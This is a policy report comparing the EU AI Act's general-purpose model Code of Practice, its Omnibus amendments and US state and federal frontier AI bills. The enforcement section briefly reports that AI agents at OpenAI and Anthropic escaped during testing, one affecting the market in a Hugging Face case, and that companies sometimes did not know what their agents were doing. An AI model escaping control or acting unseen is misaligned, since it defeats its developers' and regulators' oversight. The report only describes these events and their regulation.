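1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The company also has to consider other risks, such as those to public mental health or democratic processes.
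2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it defined in its safety framework, and allows a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model.
4. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to reduce them first, which can mean holding the model back or withdrawing one already on sale.

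Suppose a company sets a tier for models that could guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. If a new model reaches that tier, the company must put in place the safeguards its framework lists for that tier, then assess the model again. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that this reduces companies' discretion around the time of release.

The fourth step resembles the release bans that failed in California and New York, but it is softer because the company decides which risks are acceptable. The company must still justify its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. SB 53 does not require a framework to include such a step.

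The table compares the Code's safety chapter with the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| Subject | EU Code | American laws |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead with a risky model | Only if the company finds the risk acceptable under criteria it has justified | Company follows whatever its framework says |
| Manipulation of the public | Company must assess it | Outside the definition of catastrophic risk |
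| Outside checks | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | California: company says how far outsiders took part. Illinois: yearly audit from 2028 |
| What the regulator receives | Unredacted framework and a detailed report on each model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| Cyberattack by a model | Report within 5 days if serious | Reportable only in narrow cases |
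| Death caused by a model | Report within 10 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 24 hours in imminent danger |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | The framework, with redactions |

The Illinois auditor checks a company's conduct against the company's own plan, while the Code's evaluators test the model. After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its recorded reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

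A company can release a model without an outside evaluation if it explains why it qualifies for an exception. It can also skip some requirements for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed. Smaller companies may give less detail in their reports.

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. No American state receives a comparable report. The report to the AI Office includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can check how the company interpreted the results. The company must update the reports on its most capable models every six months unless little has changed.

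The Code's security rules are also more specific than SB 53's. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it protects its model weights. Under the Code, that protection has to stop a defined set of attackers, including a group of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

The Code is lighter than the American laws in a few respects. It gives companies more time to report a death than New York or Illinois does, and it makes less information public. It mentions whistleblower protection only as one sign of a healthy risk culture, although a separate EU directive protects whistleblowers. The Code mostly has companies report to a regulator, which suits a government that intends to supervise them, while the American laws rely more on outsiders reading what companies publish.

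### How the Code changed, and who signed it

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties took effect. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts said the last round would draw on an EU survey and on workshops with providers, which gave companies their own way to give input.

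The final Code covers a wider variety of systemic risks than earlier drafts did, following feedback on those drafts. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society, welcomed this change in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. The group would like later versions to give more guidance on what companies should publish.

The introduction to the safety chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, mentions "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, after feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. The exceptions to outside evaluation seem to be one of those trade-offs. Another may be the rule that lets a company deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. But a compromise over exceptions is much milder than the outcome in California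 and New York, where the stricter duties were removed altogether.

Twenty-six companies had signed by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. Meta refused, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties in other ways. The safety chapter is by far the most demanding, which suggests that strictness isn't what companies mind most. xAI's main objection was probably to the copyright chapter, since copyright rules can prevent an AI company from using a great deal of training data.

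The companies' signatures are weaker evidence of support than Anthropic's and OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois audit bill, because companies had a reason to sign even a text they disliked. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported for the news service MLex that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is exaggerated, since Meta refused to sign.

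By April 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories had grown to 28 names, not counting xAI. In September it had 21, as eight small organisations had dropped off and one had joined. No leading developer had left, so the Code kept the companies that matter for its safety chapter during its first year, even as the Commission's powers to fine them took effect.

### The Omnibus and what it postponed

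The Commission proposed to amend the Act on 19 November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the member states had hoped to agree by late April 2026, but they disagreed about products that already fall under EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the changes as the first formal amendments to the Act, and the postponement of the high-risk duties as the most consequential of them.

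When enforcement began a few days later, the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, called the Act a "clear, risk-based and durable framework", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The table shows how durable each main part of the Act had been.

| Part of the Act | Kind of rule | Original start | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses, such as social scoring | Prohibition | February 2025 | In force; the Omnibus added a ban from December 2026 |
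| Staff knowledge of AI | Training duty | February 2025 | In force, but the Omnibus weakened it |
| General-purpose models | Documentation, plus risk reduction for the most capable | August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Started on time |
| Chatbots and deepfakes | Disclosure | August 2026 | Took effect in August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Safety and quality duties | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
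| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Safety and quality duties | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

The Act's strictest rules, its prohibitions, took effect first, so strictness does not explain the order in which the rules apply. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also applies to systems that foreseeably produce such material because their provider failed to install reasonable safeguards.

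Companies had to "ensure" that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. So a duty that was already among the mildest, but covered almost every business that uses AI, was weakened.

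The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as high-risk. An AI component in a product now counts as a "safety component" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety, which excludes components meant only for convenience or efficiency. This change will remain after the delay ends, so the high-risk rules will be somewhat narrower when they apply.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped and the model duties did not

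Lightness explains some of the difference, because a duty to disclose something can usually start without much preparation. A chatbot's owner can tell people that they are talking to a machine without waiting for a technical standard, but a company that sells hiring software has to know how accurate the software must be and how to test it. The European standards meant to settle these questions were late.

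The Omnibus also gives missing standards as an official reason for the delay, along with member states' slowness in setting up authorities and procedures for checking products. This explanation is self-serving, because the same governments were partly responsible for the delay they cited, but it fits the facts better than the lightness of the rules alone. The duties on the most capable models needed just as much technical detail, and the Code supplied it. They also needed only one supervisor, the AI Office, which already existed, instead of authorities in 27 countries.

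Standards cannot be the whole explanation, though. Legislators could have written a temporary code for high-risk uses, as the experts did for models, and a late standard did not require them to narrow the definition of a safety component. The number of companies affected probably mattered more. A code for 5 to 15 companies can draw on safety frameworks that most of them already have, while one for hiring, lending, schools and medical devices would have to suit thousands of businesses with little experience of AI safety. The Omnibus notes that most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and it extends some of the concessions for these companies to slightly larger ones.

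Colorado's act covered similar uses and also met broad opposition, and the state removed most of its duties after postponing them. By early December 2026, the EU had only postponed its own duties, and the Commission was still preparing for them by collecting comments on a template for the impact assessment that some users of high-risk systems will have to complete from December 2027 (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These preparations make a quiet repeal less likely, although Colorado also prepared for its law before replacing it.

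American pressure does not explain which duties the EU delayed. The model duties fall mostly on American companies, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target them. If that pressure had decided what to postpone, the model duties would be expected to be delayed first. Instead, they started on time, while the EU gave European employers and manufacturers more time to comply. American complaints may still have strengthened general support for deregulation, at a time when the EU also cut its sustainability rules for companies.

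The model duties also had the advantage of taking effect earlier. They had applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and the leading developers had already signed the Code and spent money on complying. Postponing the high-risk duties saved companies a cost they had not yet paid in full. The Hugging Face attack happened after Parliament and the Council had both approved the Omnibus in June, so it did not affect their decision.

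### The liability proposal that the EU withdrew

The EU also dropped the AI Liability Directive before it became law. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022 to help people who sued over harm from AI. In certain cases, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, or presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The victim would still have had to show fault, and the company could have rebutted the presumption.

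In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. This was the same week that Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. The proposal had already been stuck for more than two years, so American pressure was at most a contributing cause.

The EU had adopted a stricter liability law only a few months earlier, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that liability rules fail and transparency rules survive. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury or certain other losses from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Member states must apply the directive to products sold from 9 December 2026. The EU therefore gave up a fault-based law for AI but kept strict liability for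 products in general. The general law had existed since 1985, and the dispute over its scope was not only about AI.

The directive does not replace everything that was lost. It covers defects and a limited range of harm to individuals, so it would not help a company hacked by an AI agent, and it is less useful against discrimination.

### From information requests to possible formal proceedings

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and the 29th was a Saturday.

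Some of the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission has to warn companies that an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

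In October, the Commission began examining the escapes of AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

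A company could challenge that reading in court. The Code is broader, since its signatories agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code cannot extend the Act, so a signatory in a dispute with the Commission could argue that its voluntary commitments went further than its legal duties. If a court agreed, the Act's text would stay the same, but the Act would be much less useful against the incidents that alarmed people most in 2026.

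On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

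The broad European definition of an incident brought in reports at a time when it was doubtful that SB 53 required any for the same kind of event. It did not help with incidents that nobody at the company had noticed. Civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, and to be ready to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

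In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, or €600 million for a developer with €20 billion in sales, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. By early December, there were no reports that the Commission had fined anyone under the model rules. Still, within about four months of getting its powers, it had questioned leading developers under the AI Act itself, whereas California's attorney general had to sue OpenAI under older laws. American pressure may matter more from here on, because formal proceedings could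 raise tensions with Washington, as Bloomberg notes, and the Commission can drop a case without changing any law.

### How easily the Code can change

The Code is easier to change than any of the American laws. The AI Office reviews it at least every two years and can propose updates when technology or risks change, without a vote in the European Parliament. But the Commission can only invite existing signatories to sign a new version, and they can withdraw from the current one at any time.

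This makes it harder to tighten the Code than to loosen it. Companies would have good reason to accept weaker rules, but if the AI Office proposed compulsory outside evaluation for every model, they could refuse to sign and follow only the Act, though they would face closer scrutiny. How strict the Code can be therefore depends on how actively the AI Office supervises companies that haven't signed, such as Meta.

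The Commission can also change what the Code means in practice without amending its text. Its October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report includes a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities such as overseeing risk and checking that controls work. Companies can ignore the checklist, but they would then have to defend their own interpretation of the commitment.

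The Code can become stricter without being amended. Signatories have to keep their frameworks at least at the "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the practice that developers already accept. A framework that was good enough in 2025 may therefore fall short in 2027. In California, a company can leave its framework unchanged for two years without breaking a rule, as long as it reviews the framework every year and follows it.

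The Act is more stable than the Code, but the EU amended it through the Omnibus in a little over eight months. A future amendment could postpone or narrow the model duties too. The Code would then lose most of its force, because companies sign it mainly to show that they comply with the Act.

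## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A single act of Congress could displace every state law described so far. President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have sought such an act since 2025, and the administration has also tried to restrain state laws without one. By early December 2026, none of these attempts had displaced a state frontier AI law. The most detailed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override both SB 53 and the Illinois law that requires audits, so being light did not protect SB 53. But most of the duties that would replace SB 53's are stricter, contrary to what critics of light laws predicted.

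### Two bans that failed in 2025

Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium would have covered light and strict laws alike, without replacing them. No state had a frontier AI law in force at the time, so the vote does not show whether senators would have protected one.

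The moratorium's breadth probably helped to defeat it. The consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), credited the defeat to an alliance that included social conservatives, parents' rights groups and medical professionals. Most of them had more at stake in laws on children or health care than in rules for five to eight frontier developers. A ban limited to frontier laws would give them less reason to object.

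On 18 November 2025, seven weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Trump urged House Republicans to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, or to pass one separately. That attempt failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump complained of "overregulation by the States" and of "DEI ideology" in AI models. A general ban would have covered SB 53, even though the complaint about ideology has nothing to do with safety plans.

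### The executive order, the White House framework and the FTC

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order called for a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of suing over state AI laws. States whose AI laws count as "onerous" would also lose access to some funding from BEAD, the federal broadband programme.

The order could not cancel a state law by itself. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, says that power belongs to Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The order therefore depends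 on lawsuits and the threat of lost money.

It is uncertain whether the administration officially considers SB 53 onerous. A draft of the order called SB 53 "burdensome", and the White House later opposed Utah's HB 286, which copied most of it. However, the first law the Justice Department challenged in court was a strict one, Colorado's AI Act. The department joined xAI's suit against that law in April 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for almost four months, and its equal protection argument would not apply to SB 53.

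On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Of the federal proposals, this came closest to what critics of light laws had feared, a weak national rule that states could not exceed. EPIC called the framework "light on protection". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a milder draft the same month that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. SB 53 might survive such a rule, because a company can usually publish a safety plan for California and still obey a federal law.

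The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that a state law gives way because it conflicts with federal law, even though Congress never said that it should. The FTC's example was again a strict law, which Colorado had voted to replace weeks earlier. The theory fits SB 53 poorly because Congress has not created a scheme for frontier models that SB 53 could conflict with. EPIC argued in its comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

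Courts had not settled these arguments, and Colorado replaced its act before any court ruled on whether it was constitutional. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still listed it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

The federal threats did not stop Democratic governors from signing AI laws. Illinois enacted its audit requirements, and California enacted its rules for auditors. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it, arguing that it risked a fragmented set of rules.

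### What the June draft would have overridden

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, combined preemption with substantial federal duties for frontier developers. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but would have let states keep their general laws and their power over models already in use.

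Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named two California laws the draft would override. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other concerns watermarks on AI content. The office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning replaced by federal duties. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, agrees that the draft could preempt all three. The training-data law is about as light as an AI law can be, but the draft would still override it. SB 53, California's frontier law, would be replaced by federal duties because Congress was taking up the same subject.

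The draft also copied California's deadlines for incident reports, 15 days or 24 hours in an emergency, according to Tech Times. That looks like the exchange critics had expected, in which a light state law supplies the text of the federal law that replaces it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who campaigns for AI safety rules, objected that the draft turned a state floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the draft's twice-yearly audits made it stricter than SB 53.

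Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Critics included Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

### The duties in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft, which would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees. The part on the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the bill's first sponsors.

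The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows from all three state laws. It uses SB 53's computing threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and it would require regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Its disclosure statement naming a company's owners comes from New York. Its yearly audit closely follows the Illinois model, including the rule that lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking.

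The table compares the bill with SB 53.

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Company decides what is enough | Must meet federal minimum requirements | FRONTIER Act |
| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | FRONTIER Act |
| Most incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | FRONTIER Act |
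| Stolen model weights or loss of control | Reportable only if someone dies or is hurt | Always reportable | FRONTIER Act |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No such power | Commerce Secretary can suspend its development or use | FRONTIER Act |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | FRONTIER Act |
| False statements | Bans materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Bans only knowing falsehoods in reports on new models | SB 53 |
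| Whistleblowers | Protection and a right to sue | None | SB 53 |

The bill's wider definition of an incident addresses the main complaint about SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. Any loss of control over a frontier model counts as an incident, so OpenAI could not have relied on the argument that nobody was hurt. All frontier developers could face penalties under the bill, whereas SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

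The heavier duties would also apply to a different group of companies. The bill defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A startup that earned $60 million while spending $1.2 billion would be large under the bill but not under SB 53. New York's original bill had a similar spending test.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization. The process would work as follows:

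1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses the organisation after checking its testing methods and its independence from the industry.
2. The company gives the verifier access to its unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. It judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and recommends fixes.
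4. The company has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Verification under the bill would go beyond the Illinois audit, which mostly checks whether a company followed its own plan, because a verifier could also find the plan inadequate. The bill does not require the company to make the recommended fixes, but the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The strength of the system would depend heavily on those rules. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, which may attract firms to the work but gives them less reason to be careful.

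The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully did so could go to prison for up to ten years. Companies could not go to court until the order was final, except on constitutional grounds. California's November proposal would let a company go to court straight away.

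### Three areas closed to the states

Section 9(b) of the bill would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- what developers disclose about how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which covers SB 53's safety frameworks and reports on new models
- audits and other outside checks of that work, including any registration or approval that a state requires in connection with developing a model
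- reports to state authorities about safety incidents

The sponsors' explanation of the bill, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. The bill therefore treats the stricter Illinois law the same as the two lighter ones.

A state could argue that "new" in the bill protects laws already in force, and that a duty to publish a document is not "substantive". The second argument is weak because the bill would then preempt almost nothing in an area defined as disclosure. The first is better because the wording must exclude some obligations, and the sponsors' summary is not part of the bill. A court would have to choose between the text and the sponsors' stated purpose.

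The bill would also let states keep general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting children, and conditions on what state governments buy. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI rests on general laws, so it should be able to continue. Utah could still require child protection plans for chatbots, but not the safety plans and incident reports in the rest of HB 286.

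The three areas probably don't cover bans on releasing dangerous models, liability for harm, SB 53's whistleblower protections or California's proposed power to order a shutdown. Section 9(b) would clearly end the transparency duties that states have passed, while perhaps allowing some of the strictest duties they have rejected. Companies would contest this, and could argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers, even though the bill makes those powers exclusive only among federal officials. Still, a state that had given up stricter duties to keep its disclosure rules would have made a mistake, because the bill would end those rules anyway.

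### How low would the ceiling be?

The FRONTIER Act is the best available test of the claim that light state laws lead to a low federal ceiling. Judging by the text as introduced, the claim is mostly wrong about how low the ceiling would be. The ceiling would be stricter than SB 53 on nearly every duty the two share, and stricter than Illinois's law on outside checks for the largest companies. The federal reporting deadline also tightened, from 15 days in the June text, as in California, to 72 hours in the July text, as in New York and Illinois. The drafters may have taken the strictest version that several states had already passed. If so, states that go further than SB 53 help to raise the federal standard.

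Critics are right that a federal ceiling on state rules creates risks even when it is high. The ban on state rules would cover anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to developers above the computing threshold. A state could not require a small company with a dangerous biology model to publish its safety tests, even though no federal rule would require it either. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature anticipated that smaller developers might one day need regulating.

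The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Federal coverage could therefore shrink without a vote in Congress, but expanding it would require a new act.

The ban on state rules has no separate start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. Unless a court read "new" as protecting existing laws, California could lose its power to enforce SB 53 months before the federal duties replacing it began.

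State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue over violations, which would give states some protection against an administration that does not enforce the law. But if the federal attorney general sued first, a state could not sue over the same violation while the federal case was pending. The federal attorney general could also sue after a state did, and the state's case would then have to wait.

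The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, but July's FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. Keith reports that Utah's Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year provision in the bill, saying three years is "a lifetime in AI". Fiefia seems to have meant the June draft. His objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, under which a state would have to wait for Congress to act however much the technology changed.

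### The case for one national standard

Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. In a discussion in May, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, another think tank, added that preemption becomes harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws.

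CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast, the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. In the same analysis, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

The patchwork argument is strongest for laws on everyday uses of AI. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. He also warned that small businesses might withdraw from some states. Both problems are smaller under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, because much of their text matches and the heaviest duties fall only on large companies. A developer that reports every incident within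 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states.

A better argument for federal frontier rules is that catastrophic risks cross state lines. Fiefia partly accepts it. He told the panel that the federal government should deal with those risks, while states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. A stolen model can do damage anywhere, and a federal department can obtain classified information about the thieves that a state emergency office may never see. This is a reason for Congress to act, but it does not explain why states should be barred from adding to federal rules.

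States mainly reply that Congress has not acted. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose laws federal lawmakers can build on, as the FRONTIER Act does with three state laws. He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the June draft. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the draft's preemption clause in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. Their fear is reasonable, because companies could try to stretch a phrase such as "regulating the development" to cover rules about how a finished product behaves.

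Butler responded to the demand for uniformity by arguing that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If the federal law were strong enough, he said, states would have little left to add, and courts could resolve direct conflicts under ordinary conflict preemption. Companies would still face the possibility of a state later going further.

### Trahan's change to a floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a new summary of the bill, in which "floor preemption" replaces section 9(b). The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build new models.

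This would reverse the effect that supporters of light laws had hoped for, because under a federal floor higher than SB 53, stricter state provisions would be more likely to survive. The stricter federal deadline would override SB 53's 15-day deadline, but the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's panel recommended would survive if California enacted it.

Some comparisons would be harder than comparing two deadlines. Suppose California assigned evaluators to companies but required reports once a year, while federal law let companies choose their verifiers but required reports every six months. Either system could count as more protective. Congress would have to say who decides, and whether to compare the laws duty by duty or as a whole. If courts compared whole laws, SB 53 might lose its whistleblower protections because its other provisions were weaker than the federal ones.

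Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might advance the bill without him. The original bill offered Republicans uniform national rules in return for audits and emergency powers. A floor would keep the audits but remove most of the uniformity, which would explain his reluctance. Trahan's office had quoted nine organisations praising the July version, but CCIA was not among them, so the new version may do little to attract the trade groups.

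### The midterms and the new Congress

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. Hakeem Jeffries is due to become speaker. A federal ceiling that most Democrats oppose is therefore much less likely to reach a vote, and Trahan no longer needs Obernolte's support to get a federal floor through the House.

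Passing the bill would be harder in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. If all Democrats voted together, they would still need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and he has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, which a floor with audits would not provide. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

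Some Republicans might vote for such a bill. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Hendrix cites, 53 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 cosponsors from both parties for the original FRONTIER Act, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. A bill that does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

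The original bill will also face competing proposals. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. These proposals are far stricter than SB 53. They give Democrats more to disagree about, but they may mainly make Trahan's version look moderate.

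If no bill passes, the state laws will stay in force unless a court blocks them. The elections put supporters of state regulation in a better position if that happens. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of government in six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in Texas and four other states, which should leave the administration with fewer allies in disputes over state AI laws.

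Scott Wiener will join the House in January. His agenda includes fines and whistleblower protections, as SB 53 does, and adds independently verified safety standards. He may have to vote on whether federal law should override SB 53.

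## How disclosure and liability laws in other fields have fared

American frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to know how they will hold up over decades. SB 53, the oldest of them, had been in force for only eleven months by early December 2026, and the Illinois audits do not start until 2028. But governments have long used disclosure laws against investment fraud, pollution and unhealthy food, and scholars have studied which of those laws grew stronger and which weakened.

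### Disclosure laws that grew and disclosure laws that stalled

Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, asked why some American disclosure laws improve while others turn into costly paperwork. They began with a problem that the political scientist James Q. Wilson had described. A disclosure law imposes its costs on a few companies, which have a strong reason to organise against it, while each of the many people it helps gains only a little. Legislators usually pass such laws after a scandal or disaster, and public support fades as the crisis passes.

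These scholars call a disclosure law sustainable only if it improves over time, by covering more of the problem, producing more accurate information or attracting more users. Staying in force is not enough, because a law that doesn't change tends to become useless as markets change and companies find loopholes.

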